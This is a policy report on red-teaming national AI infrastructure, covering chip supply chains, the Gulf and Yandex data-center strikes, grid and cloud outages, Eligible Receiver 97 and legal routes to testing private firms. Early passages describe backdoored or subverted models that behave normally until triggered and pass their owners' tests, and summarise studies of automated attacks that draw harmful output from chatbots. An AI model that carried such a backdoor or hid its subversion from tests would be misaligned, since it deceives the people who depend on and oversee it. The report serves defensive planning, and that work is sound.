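# Red-teaming attacks on national AI infrastructure: how governments can find the weaknesses that are not obvious

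## What national AI infrastructure is and what a red team does

National AI infrastructure is everything a country needs to build and run AI: chips, data centers, power, cooling, networks, software, data, skilled people, and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). In red-teaming, a group of experts plans or carries out attacks as a real adversary would, so that the defender can learn from them. A red team for AI infrastructure works out how a hostile state would steal, corrupt or switch off systems the country relies on.

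That reliance is already considerable. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a study of US data centers by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, reports more than 440 public-sector uses of AI whose outputs are the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. It also reports that 60% of the operators of US critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport, have adopted AI. Hostile states have noticed this reliance, and Iranian drones struck data centers in the Gulf in March 2026.

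### From chip to user

Published diagrams of the layers differ. The chip designer NVIDIA draws a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, with no separate layer for data. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, puts computing power, cloud infrastructure and data beneath the models. A defender who works from only one of these diagrams may miss a layer. It is safer to follow one AI model through all the layers, and the example here is an invented language model that a tax agency uses to answer letters.

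According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, Nvidia has over 80% of the market for the graphics processors that do most AI work. Nvidia has no chip factories of its own, so the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors it designs. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use TSMC technologies. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines precise enough for the latest generations of chips. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Almost no country is home to more than one or two of these firms. A country's national AI infrastructure is therefore the infrastructure it relies on, and much of that is under another government's jurisdiction.

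The finished chips go into a data center, which needs large amounts of electricity and cooling. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the draw of large sites at tens to hundreds of megawatts. Training a model concentrates that demand over a sustained period, while inference (running the trained model to answer users) goes on around the clock. A local utility or the regional grid supplies the power. The water often comes from a much smaller organization. The American Security Project found that most water systems serving the big US data center clusters are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with very few IT staff. Inside the building, industrial control systems from a small set of vendors run the pumps, power distribution and fire suppression.

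According to the research group Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent it from cloud companies. The developer of the tax agency's model therefore quite likely rents its hardware too, with no say over the data center's locks or its contract with the water company.

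The developer trains the model on the rented machines. Its staff gather text and other data from public and private sources, and their code reaches the chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software environment and the de facto industry standard. Training produces the weights, which the developer copies to inference servers. Another layer of software connects those servers to the world through orchestration tools, which chain tasks together, and gateways, which put many models behind one address. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes much of this software as young, fast-changing and poorly secured for the role it now plays. When a taxpayer's letter arrives, it travels over a telecom network to the gateway and on to a server, and the answer returns the same way. A dozen organizations help produce that answer, and the agency probably has a contract with one or two of them.

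The state may also lack a single office that oversees the chain. US policy recognizes 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, each with an agency responsible for managing its risks, and AI data centers are not one of them. The American Security Project wants Washington to make them the seventeenth. For now, they fall under several sectors and agencies, and other regulators oversee the power and water systems that supply them.

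### Theft, tampering and shutdown

Information security classifies the harm an attacker can do as a loss of confidentiality (theft), integrity (tampering) or availability (shutdown). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on corrupted models, applies this scheme to AI and gives an example of each.

- **Confidentiality** fails when someone steals a model's weights. The thief can then run the model without having paid to train it, and because the owner still has its own copy, the loss may go unnoticed.
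- **Integrity** fails when someone plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger of the attacker's choosing.
- **Availability** fails when a denial-of-service attack, a flood of bogus traffic, disrupts a data center.

Tampering with a model can have two aims. Model sabotage makes the model less capable, and ordinary performance checks will often catch it. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker, either always or only under conditions the attacker chooses, and a subverted model may do well on every test its owner runs.

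Banerjee and Aarne consider integrity the neglected one of the three. They write that theft has received growing attention and that the market takes care of availability, because a company loses revenue and customers in an outage. The market argument holds for companies but is weaker for states. A cloud provider loses fees and some goodwill during an outage, but a country whose tax office, hospitals and grid operators all rely on the same few sites loses far more, and no customer's contract covers the total. There may also be nowhere to move the work, since the American Security Project reports that demand for AI computing exceeds supply. A government should not assume that commercial incentives have already given it the resilience it needs.

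### What separates a red team from other tests

The "red" in "red team" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop wargame that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice from there to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and then to the National Security Agency, which began using independent evaluators to test classified computer systems in the 1980s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red team units, partly to stop planners from agreeing with each other too easily.

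The official US definition still reflects that history. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". The team's purpose is to improve security by showing the effects of successful attacks and what works for the defenders, known as the blue team. NIST's *red team exercise* entry adds that the attack is aimed at the organization's missions or business processes, under real-world conditions. Missions matter because an attacker can stop an organization from doing what it exists to do without breaking into its best-guarded computer, or into any computer at all.

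Several cheaper tests go by similar names. Suppose an invented data center has a controller that runs its cooling pumps.

A compliance audit compares the organization with a written standard. The auditor asks whether a policy covers the controller and whether somebody has reviewed it this year. CIS, the Center for Internet Security, publishes a set of controls that shows how this works in practice. To score an organization's penetration testing program, the assessor checks that the document exists, counts how many of five required components it contains, and fails it if the last update is more than twelve months old. For the external test itself, the assessor checks the date. An organization could pass both items in a year when every tester got in. (Other items in the same control do count repairs, so the scheme as a whole is not blind to results.)

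A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known flaws. It would report only that the controller runs outdated software. A penetration test also exploits the flaw to see how far an intruder could get and what business process would be disrupted. Human testers do most of this work, usually within a scope the owner has set in advance.

A red team adopts the goals and methods of a particular adversary, such as a state that wants to stop a training run for a month, and works out how that adversary would do it. The team might exploit a flaw in a controller, or it might instead target a maintenance contractor, the water supply or a tired night-shift employee. According to CIS, penetration tests and red teams both exploit weaknesses, but a red team does so to find out how the organization would withstand a specific attacker.

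The simpler tests are still worth paying for. They are cheap and repeatable, and they find the obvious weaknesses that any attacker would try first. Running them before the red team starts keeps it from wasting its client's time on flaws a scan would have caught.

### What "AI red-teaming" has come to mean

In the AI industry, "red-teaming" now usually means trying to make a chatbot produce harmful answers, such as instructions for a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. A tester types the prompts or has another model generate them. This kind of test does not check physical equipment such as cooling pumps. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines red-teaming as adversarial probing of generative AI to uncover harms, and reviews 228 such exercises and methods, 190 of them automated.

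The industry's red-teaming has broadened as models have become agents that use tools and take actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes tests for harmful text from tests for harmful actions, such as an agent replying politely while leaking data through one of its tools. This broader testing covers the agent's tools but still leaves out the data center, the staff and the power supply.

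Majumdar and colleagues object that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking but has shrunk, in AI, to a search for flaws in existing models. They propose "micro" red-teaming, which examines the model, and "macro" red-teaming, which examines the system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Macro red-teaming includes early questions such as whether the project needs AI at all. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from computer security. They write that an AI system is a model wrapped in many layers of ordinary software, and that attackers target the weakest link, whichever layer it is in. Components that are each safe alone can fail in combination. A system with flawed parts can also be safe if the controls around them are good enough, so a flaw in the model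 does not necessarily endanger the system.

Sinha and colleagues also offer some evidence that the two professions have diverged, drawn from an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory agreement with the host, the scanning or the conventional break-in that are routine for a cyber team. The review covers only published work, and company teams may do more than they write up, but reporting habits alone are unlikely to explain such a complete gap.

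Sinha and colleagues set out the opposing case, that AI and ordinary software may differ in kind. A programmer can often repair a software bug with a few lines of code, while many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. On this view, AI needs its own disclosure centers and bug bounties, and forcing it into the habits of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change. This is a persuasive argument for specialists but a weaker one for testing the model alone, because attackers can target more than the model. For a government worried about a hostile state, the critics of testing the model alone have the stronger argument. Their reasoning also applies to substations and chip plants, though most of their examples concern software and organizations.

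Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks with the same attacking model and method, changing only the written instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm. They conclude that the risks an exercise covers are "a design decision rather than a discovery". Their attackers were language models, so the size of the effect may be different for a human team at a data center, but instructions plausibly shape what that team finds too. For example, if a ministry's brief names only its largest data centers, the team will report weaknesses in those.

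### The claim under examination

People who argue for red-teaming infrastructure commonly say that the most damaging weaknesses are often not the obvious ones. This claim is hard to test until both terms are defined. Here, a weakness is obvious if it is in a part of the infrastructure that a defender would rank first by size, cost or visibility, and it is among the most damaging if losing that part would do the most harm. The claim is then that these two rankings often differ near the top.

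In a hypothetical case, a defender ranks a $4 billion data hall first and a $20,000 license server fortieth. If the hall burns down, a second site takes over its work within two days, but if the license server fails, the software at both sites stops for three weeks. The server is an important weakness that is not obvious. It is also a hidden dependency, meaning that several parts of the system rely on it but examining each part alone does not reveal this.

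The general reason to expect such cases is that AI systems share components. *SoK* (2026), a study of how advanced AI changes the risks to critical infrastructure, points out that many deployments may rely on the same model, library or update channel, so one compromise upstream can reach them all. This is a reason to look for such weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often a search will find one. The chip supply chain is a counterexample because its critical weakness is obvious. TSMC's plants are enormous, expensive and famous, and losing them would be a catastrophe for AI everywhere.

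The claim can look stronger than it is for two reasons. The first is that people can mistake a mundane weakness for a hidden one. An inference server without a password is a mundane weakness that a routine scan should find. It supports the claim only if losing the server would do great harm and the defender had ranked it low. The second reason is hindsight, because after an exercise people can present any finding as a revelation or as something everybody knew. The remedy is for the defender to write down a ranking before the red team starts.

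A government that wants to red-team its own AI infrastructure should take the work in order. It first needs a mandate, because private companies own most of the systems and attacking them without permission is a crime. It then decides which consequences matter most, before a favorite attack can bias the choice. Next it describes the adversary, including its resources, on a scale of operational capacity from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). It then maps the dependencies through which that adversary could cause those consequences. The red team runs the exercise either as a tabletop discussion that touches no real system or as a live test under written rules of engagement. The results need careful assessment, since a failed attack may mean either a strong defense or a weak team. Finally, the weaknesses are repaired, and a repair is complete only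 after the red team has tried the same attack again.

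## What recent attacks and outages revealed

Between July 2024 and October 2026, two military campaigns and two accidents caused large-scale disruption to data centers or the cloud services inside them. These events allow a first test of the claim that the most damaging weaknesses are often not the obvious ones. The test is rough because none of the operators had published a ranking of its weaknesses beforehand, so the size, cost and visibility of each part serve as a proxy for what a defender would have predicted.

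### Iran's strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its cloud data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with separate power, far enough from the next zone that a fire or flood should not reach both. The AWS region in the United Arab Emirates has three zones, and careful customers run their software in at least two.

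On March 1, 2026, at the start of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, drones hit a data center in one of those zones and set it on fire. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a copy of Amazon's status updates, records the hours that followed. Firefighters shut off the building's power and backup generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to switch anything back on. For the rest of that day, the design mostly worked. Amazon's main storage service, S3, kept running because it can lose any one zone. But customers trying to leave the failed zone could not detach network addresses from machines without power for hours, and replacement machines were slow to start because so many customers were moving into the other two zones.

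About 17 hours after the first hit, a second zone lost power. S3 then failed at a high rate for both reading and writing. Nobody could start a new virtual machine anywhere in the region, including in the third zone, which no drone had hit. Customers also had trouble with the web console and command-line tools for managing their systems, which they needed to get their data out. Many other Amazon services depend on S3 and on a database called DynamoDB, so engineers had to restore those two first.

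In Bahrain, a drone landed near a facility and damaged it. Amazon, quoted in Fortune (2026), reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out the fires in the two countries. Customers of Gulf banks noticed quickly. The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app was down because of what the bank called a regional IT disruption.

On March 1, Amazon estimated that repairs would take several hours. By March 2 the estimate was at least a day, and Tom's Hardware reported that it later grew to months. A second Bahrain zone failed in April and took that whole region offline (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone that the drones hit first. It was still replacing equipment in the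 UAE and promised its next report on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, according to an Amazon statement in Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

A defender would have predicted the attack itself. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes data centers as visible, costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, and notes that Iranian state media justified the Bahrain strike by citing the site's support for US military and intelligence work. Although Brookings wrote this after the attack, a very large building within range of Iranian drones would obviously be at risk in a war with Iran.

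Protections that looked separate failed together. A backup generator protects a data center when the grid fails, but it is useless if a fire commander orders all electricity off. Spreading work over three availability zones (AZs) protects against accidents, which seldom happen in two places at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each zone has a 1% chance of a long outage in any year and that the causes are unrelated. The chance of losing two or more zones in the same year is then about 0.03%. In an attack, the causes are no longer unrelated, because whoever can reach one zone can probably reach the next. Amazon conceded that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*.

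Data-residency rules also limited where some customers could move. Amazon urged customers to move to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia, as far as their data-residency requirements allowed. It has only one region in the UAE, so an organization that must keep its data in the country had no other Amazon region to use. A government that makes such a rule to protect its data may therefore confine that data to a few buildings.

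### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, runs the country's most popular search engine as well as mail, payment, taxi, delivery and cloud services. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centers within a week: Sasovo on the night of October 7–8, then Kaluga, then Vladimir on the night of October 10–11. Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, and Kaluga lost part of its equipment. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) puts the combined capacity of the three sites at about 115 megawatts.

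Yandex's own services failed first. People could not reach their mail, order taxis or food, or pay with Yandex Pay, and some wrote that all their money was frozen. Users in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food either. The company's voice assistant and the devices connected to it stopped working in some homes. The failures then reached organizations that rent Yandex's computers. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists problems with news sites, a fast-food chain's app, the online services of Pulkovo airport in St. Petersburg, and glucose monitoring for people with diabetes.

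Yandex advised its cloud customers to consider recovery plans beyond switching between parts of its own cloud, and it reportedly arranged for three competitors to take in customers' data and services. A month later, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026), it had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud data and permanently lost the rest. Antoniuk also reports that on October 10, two days after the first strike, Yandex changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drones. The change weakens the argument that the market will ensure availability. The outage hurt Yandex, which withdrew its financial guidance for the year, but the new terms shift part of the loss to customers who had no say in where the data centers stood.

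Much of the early commentary was about chips. The buildings that were hit held all three of the supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI models, which run on Nvidia A100 processors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* judged that Russia could not easily replace these processors. The United States restricted sales of the American-designed chips to Russia in 2022, and Russia has no domestic chip of the same class. Estimating how far a loss of computing delays a country's AI development requires a separate model.

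Four specialists interviewed for Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) were convinced that the damage was serious, and they pointed to the cooling system as a cause that was not obvious. The data centers cool their machines with filtered outside air, which a fire elsewhere on the site could fill with soot. Because the carbon in soot conducts electricity, the particles could short-circuit boards that the fire had not reached. Cleaning might take months, and replacing the Nvidia chips could take years.

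Yandex then contradicted this account. According to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026), the company said on October 26 that all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them out and was installing them at new sites. Yandex has an obvious interest in saying so, but the specialists had not inspected the equipment. If the company is right, the chips could be trucked out within three weeks, even though the buildings were fixed targets. The case would then be a warning to anyone looking for hidden weaknesses, because the soot theory failed to predict the outcome despite being detailed, technically sound and put forward by experts.

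Russian planners should have foreseen the strikes. Iran had attacked Amazon's sites seven months earlier, and Russia had damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers in late September. Kyiv called its attacks retaliation. The loss of Yandex's mail and taxi services was also predictable. The spread to glucose monitors and an airport was harder to foresee, though perhaps only from outside the company, since a supplier can know about dependencies that the state relying on it does not. Yandex Cloud's billing records would have listed its customers, who numbered about 64,000 in mid-2026, but a health ministry or an aviation regulator would probably have had no reason to ask for that list.

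### The load loss in Northern Virginia

The world's largest cluster of data centers is in Northern Virginia. On July 10, 2024, a surge arrester, a device that protects a power line from lightning, failed on a high-voltage line there. Data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, disconnected from the grid almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces standards for the grid, published a review in January 2025.

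According to NERC's reconstruction, the power line's automatic switches worked as intended. They disconnect a line when it develops a fault and then try to reconnect it, since most faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another fault, and the area's voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and computers can normally run through a dip that short on the batteries of an uninterruptible power supply.

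Some of the battery systems also counted the dips. A typical setting treated three dips within a minute as a sign that the grid was unreliable, and switched the data center to its backup supply until somebody reconnected it by hand. That rule is sensible for one building, but many buildings had similar rules and were exposed to the same dips, so they all switched off the grid together without the power company disconnecting any of them.

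When a grid suddenly loses demand, it has too much power, and both voltage and frequency rise. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, above the normal 60, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports voltage to bring the voltage down, but there was no blackout. NERC was concerned that grid planners had long prepared for suddenly losing a large power plant but not for suddenly losing so much demand, and that data centers are growing quickly. It has since issued alerts about large loads, including one in September 2025 that recommended better studies and testing of how these customers behave during a disturbance.

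In this case, the data centers endangered the grid, whereas their defenders usually worry that the grid will fail. The cause was a protective setting that nobody had examined across all the sites at once, and an inspector who visited each building separately could have approved them all.

### The October 2025 cloud outage

Late on October 19, 2025, part of Amazon's cloud failed, although no building was damaged. The fault began in Northern Virginia, the company's oldest cloud region, in the automated system that updates the addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Software looks up DynamoDB by name, and the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, converts that name into the numerical addresses of working machines.

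According to Amazon's account of the outage, one program writes plans that list the addresses DynamoDB should use. Three copies of a second program apply the plans, working independently so that the failure of one does no harm. That night one copy fell far behind. Another copy applied a newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its outdated one, and the clean-up deleted the outdated plan while it was in use. This left the directory entry for DynamoDB empty, and the automation could not repair it.

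Engineers restored the entry by hand in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted until the following afternoon. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers relies on DynamoDB and had lost track of many of them while the database was down. When DynamoDB returned, the management system had too large a backlog to catch up, and customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for hours more. The fault was in Virginia, but the services it disrupted included the messaging app Signal, Lloyds Bank and the website of Britain's tax authority.

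A defender would have ranked the Northern Virginia region near the top of any list of weak points. An experienced engineer would have named DNS as a likely cause, because naming failures have caused large outages before. The precise sequence of events and the role of redundancy were surprising, since the error could occur only because several copies were working at once. Few people would have guessed that recovery would take several times as long as the repair.

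Less than five months later, when drones disrupted Amazon's cloud in the UAE, DynamoDB was again one of the two services that Amazon had to restore before the others could recover. Anyone who had read Amazon's account of the October outage could have predicted this dependency.

### How the claim fares so far

The most severe damage came from military strikes on obvious targets. In the Gulf and Yandex strikes, the attackers chose large, visible buildings, and only these strikes destroyed data or put sites out of action for weeks or months. The October 2025 outage ended within a day. In Virginia, the data centers kept running on backup power, and the grid stayed up. The Gulf and Yandex strikes are therefore counterexamples to the claim that the most serious weaknesses are not obvious.

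Much of the harm in all four cases still spread through weaknesses that a list ranked by size would leave out. A fire commander's order disabled the backup power, and the loss of two zones crippled a third. In Virginia, a counter in a battery system removed more demand from the grid than the loss of most single data centers would. These weaknesses determined how far the damage reached and how long it lasted. Two of them also caused trouble on their own, by accident and at random times. An adversary who understood such a weakness could choose when to exploit it, and might do more damage than the accidents did.

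Four cases are too few to show how often either kind of weakness is the worst. They are also unrepresentative, because all four were too conspicuous to hide. If a state quietly corrupted a model or degraded a cooling system, the victim might never notice, might mistake the damage for a fault, or might keep it secret. Amazon first reported even the Gulf strikes on its status page as "a localized power issue", and took almost 36 hours to attribute the damage to drones. But the lack of reports is not evidence that covert sabotage is common, so it cannot support the argument that the worst weaknesses are hidden.

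### Using incidents to plan an exercise

Incidents are a cheap source of ideas for a red team, and they have an advantage over invented scenarios, because an operator cannot dismiss as far-fetched something that has already happened. The useful part is the mechanism, separated from the place where it occurred. Few countries need to plan for drones over Sasovo in particular, but every country with data centers can put questions like these to its operators:

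- Who outside the company can order the generators off, and who decides when they may restart?
- How many brief voltage dips send each site to backup power, and has anyone compared the settings across sites?
- Do the tools for moving data out of a failed site depend on that site?
- Which public services have their only copy of something in one building?

A timeline is as useful as a list of questions. For example, a hypothetical ministry that keeps its records at two sites could replay the first day of the Gulf strikes on paper. At hour zero, a fire starts at site A, and firefighters cut all the power. Staff move the work to site B, as planned. At hour 17, site B fails as well. The ministry has a third set of backups in another country, but staff discover that the only index to those backups and the keys to decrypt them were at site A, so the ministry still has its data but cannot use it.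 If the exercise had included only the first failure, it would have ended at hour one with a good result and missed this problem.

Near misses deserve the same attention as disasters. The Virginia incident was a near miss, and it is well understood because NERC had the authority to collect data from many companies and publish its findings. Most operators keep reports of near misses to themselves, so a government that wants them will need similar authority.

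A red team that studies only past incidents will mainly prepare its client for repeats of them, and one whose brief focuses on drones will mostly produce findings about drones. A sensible plan uses part of the exercise to test known failure mechanisms and leaves the team free to look for others in the rest.

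## Getting a mandate, and access to private companies

Before a red team can start, somebody with enough authority must order the exercise, and the owner of each system must agree to the attack or be legally required to accept it. Advocates cite Eligible Receiver 97 as the precedent for AI. In that US exercise, a red team broke into Pentagon networks in June 1997. The government owned those networks, but private companies own most AI infrastructure.

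### Eligible Receiver 97

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, directed a series of exercises called Eligible Receiver to test how the Pentagon handles a crisis without warning. A declassified briefing, *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97*, describes the June 9–13, 1997 exercise as the first large test of the response to an attack on information systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the red team. According to *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), the team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies, and staff from several agencies formed the blue team.

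The red team could use only equipment and software that anyone could obtain. According to Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, the rules excluded classified attack code. Even so, the plan needed very senior approval. Richard Marshall, then a senior NSA lawyer, told the magazine that he had to persuade the top lawyers of the NSA and the Pentagon, and later Attorney General Janet Reno, that the exercise would not break the law or bring down the internet. NSA security staff found his activities so odd that they questioned him as a possible spy.

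The exercise began with a tabletop game in which the team used public sources to work out how to attack the power grids and 911 emergency lines of eight American cities, without touching them. The team then broke into real military networks, including those of the National Military Command Center and Pacific Command, where it changed and removed data, interrupted email and disrupted phone service. Security Magazine reports that it gained full control of more than 35 government networks. Martelle found that the exercise also had a physical phase, which was not made public until 2018. Role-players hijacked a ship at sea, and the scenario included attacks on satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii, with four civilian hostages. The red team's chief targeting officer said the team had the defenders "on the run by the third day" and used about 30% of what it could have.

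The Pentagon had little ability to detect the intrusions and great difficulty working out who was behind them. It had no structure for coordinating its own defense, let alone for working with private companies. According to a Marine general's notes, officers could not tell a crime from an act of war, so they did not know whether the police or the military should respond.

Repairs began quickly. *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of slides from the weeks after the exercise, shows specialists visiting the affected commands from June 23. By then or soon after, the NSA had given 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that runs military networks. The slides also include a plan to test the fixes in later exercises. In December 1998 the Pentagon created its first joint command for defending computer networks, which eventually became part of US Cyber Command.

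Both the exercise and a real intrusion led to the new command. In February 1998, intruders got into Pentagon computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system, and the FBI traced them to two 16-year-olds in California. The Pentagon's briefing treats this incident as confirmation of the exercise's findings. The incident is also evidence that the Pentagon had not repaired the obvious weaknesses in the eight months since the exercise. Marshall later said that officials applied some lessons and postponed others for reasons of policy and money.

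The exercise's reputation deserves some caution because much of the record is still secret and several of the best-known accounts come from people who ran it. E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* quotes a scholar who called the exercise "a myth that functions even without proof". It offers mixed evidence about hidden weaknesses. The computer flaws were ordinary ones that common tools could exploit, but no scan would have revealed that nobody was in charge of the defense.

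### Extending the idea to AI companies

Banerjee and Aarne cite Eligible Receiver 97 as the model for a US program to red-team the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies would set it up. Intelligence teams would try to get into a company's training data, computing clusters and development systems. Private specialists would be given access at the start and try to sabotage or subvert a model. Banerjee and Aarne separate these jobs because few people are experts in both state-level intrusion and attacks on machine learning.

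The program would begin with a pilot at one or two large companies that volunteer. Two or three more volunteers could join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for frontier developers that the government has designated as critical infrastructure or that hold federal contracts above a dollar value the proposal doesn't specify. The government would classify the results to keep them from attackers, and share anonymized lessons among the participants.

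A gradual start is sensible, because neither side has done this before and a failed first exercise could end the program. But the volunteers will probably be the companies most confident in their defenses, so a good result in the pilot would be weak evidence about other companies. Anonymity will also offer little protection when only two companies take part. A larger problem is that the program covers developers but leaves out most of the organizations they depend on. The developer of the tax agency's model could pass every round while nobody tested the cloud company that owns its servers or the utility that supplies the water. Classification makes it harder to add such organizations later, since a small water utility may have no employee with the clearance to read a finding about its own pumps.

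How much priority does such a program deserve? Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, put a related question to experts. They held five scoping interviews and then a workshop at which 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated possible projects for importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing projects with the same aim. They then calculated:

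cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

Writing specifications for top-tier red-teaming of AI companies came second on the published list for cost-effectiveness. It had the third-highest score, but the list omits protocols for auditing AI companies, which scored higher and were already listed among the most important projects. Red-team specifications did not make the top ten for importance, scoring 18.0 against 35.2 for the tenth project and 46.9 for the first, a national strategy to deter attacks on AI. The experts disagreed about the specifications more than usual, with a standard deviation of 1.22 points on the original five-point scale, against an average of 0.89 for all 68 projects.

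These rankings are fragile. Gekker and colleagues converted the five-point ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one expert who changes a rating from 4 to 5 adds 90 points and raises the average of a 14-person panel by more than six. The count of existing projects is also uncertain, because it covers only public work and governments often keep elite red-teaming secret. Finding one rival to a project that appears to have none halves its score.

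Some of the authors also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Three of them, including Gekker, work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments, and two of the three own equity in it. They disclose that several recommendations, including the red-team specifications, could expand Irregular's market, and that its researchers helped design the study. RAND, the research organization that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias. The commercial interest is a reason to treat the ranking with some care, but one suggestion in the paper goes against Irregular's interest. Gekker and colleagues write that government-run red-teaming that draws on real intelligence can be better than commercial red-teaming, and that no commercial service can fully imitate the most capable states (OC5).

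### Four routes to access

**Consent** is the quickest route to access. Once a company signs an agreement, an attack that would otherwise be a crime becomes lawful without new legislation. But a company can consent only for what it controls. A developer that rents its servers cannot authorize a break-in at the cloud company's building, and the cloud company cannot authorize an attack on the substation that powers it. The government has to get consent from the owner of every system it wants to test, and any owner can refuse, exclude its weakest systems or withdraw halfway through.

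**Contract terms** give a government leverage as a customer. The United States already uses contracts to set security rules through FedRAMP, a common standard for cloud services that host federal systems. A clause requiring suppliers to accept red-teaming could work the same way. It would also have the same limit. The American Security Project points out that 70–77% of critical infrastructure operators are privately owned and fall outside FedRAMP. A contract also binds only the company that signs it, so the tax agency would have to make its developer impose the same clause on the cloud company, which would have to impose it on its own suppliers. A government that depends on one of a few large providers may have little leverage to insist on such a clause.

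**Critical-infrastructure law** can reach companies that sell nothing to the government. A US statute of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems "so vital" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper from an advocacy group, sets out four tests that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed for adding a sector:

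- Its parts provide a common function to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting it would be debilitating.
- Existing rules do not adequately manage its risks.
- It would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

The group wants the President to designate AI on this basis. Designation would give the sector a lead agency, a definition of who belongs to it and formal channels for sharing information, but it would not by itself oblige anyone to admit a red team. The American Security Project describes lead agencies as having authority to set minimum security requirements. But Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress for a separate power to set them for AI, which suggests that designation alone may not be enough. A government that wants to compel testing should therefore ask its legislature explicitly for that power.

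**Resident inspectors** would work inside a company permanently. Gekker and colleagues take the idea from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. They suggest that near-continuous testing of AI companies may be more valuable than occasional exercises. An inspector who is there every day can notice habits that visitors rarely see, such as staff propping open a door at shift change or sharing a password when the normal system is slow.

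The nuclear comparison has limits. A reactor needs a license and stays in one place, while an AI developer may train one model on rented machines in several states or countries. Inspectors who spend years with the same colleagues may grow reluctant to criticize them. Each inspector is also another insider whom a hostile state could try to recruit. Inspectors are therefore better suited to preparing exercises and checking what happens afterwards than to replacing the red team.

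The practical course for most governments is to start with companies that consent to testing, add testing clauses to contracts as they come up for renewal, and seek legal powers over essential companies that refuse or have no government contract. Legislation can take years, so drafting should start during the pilot, when officials are learning which refusals matter.

### What the law allows now

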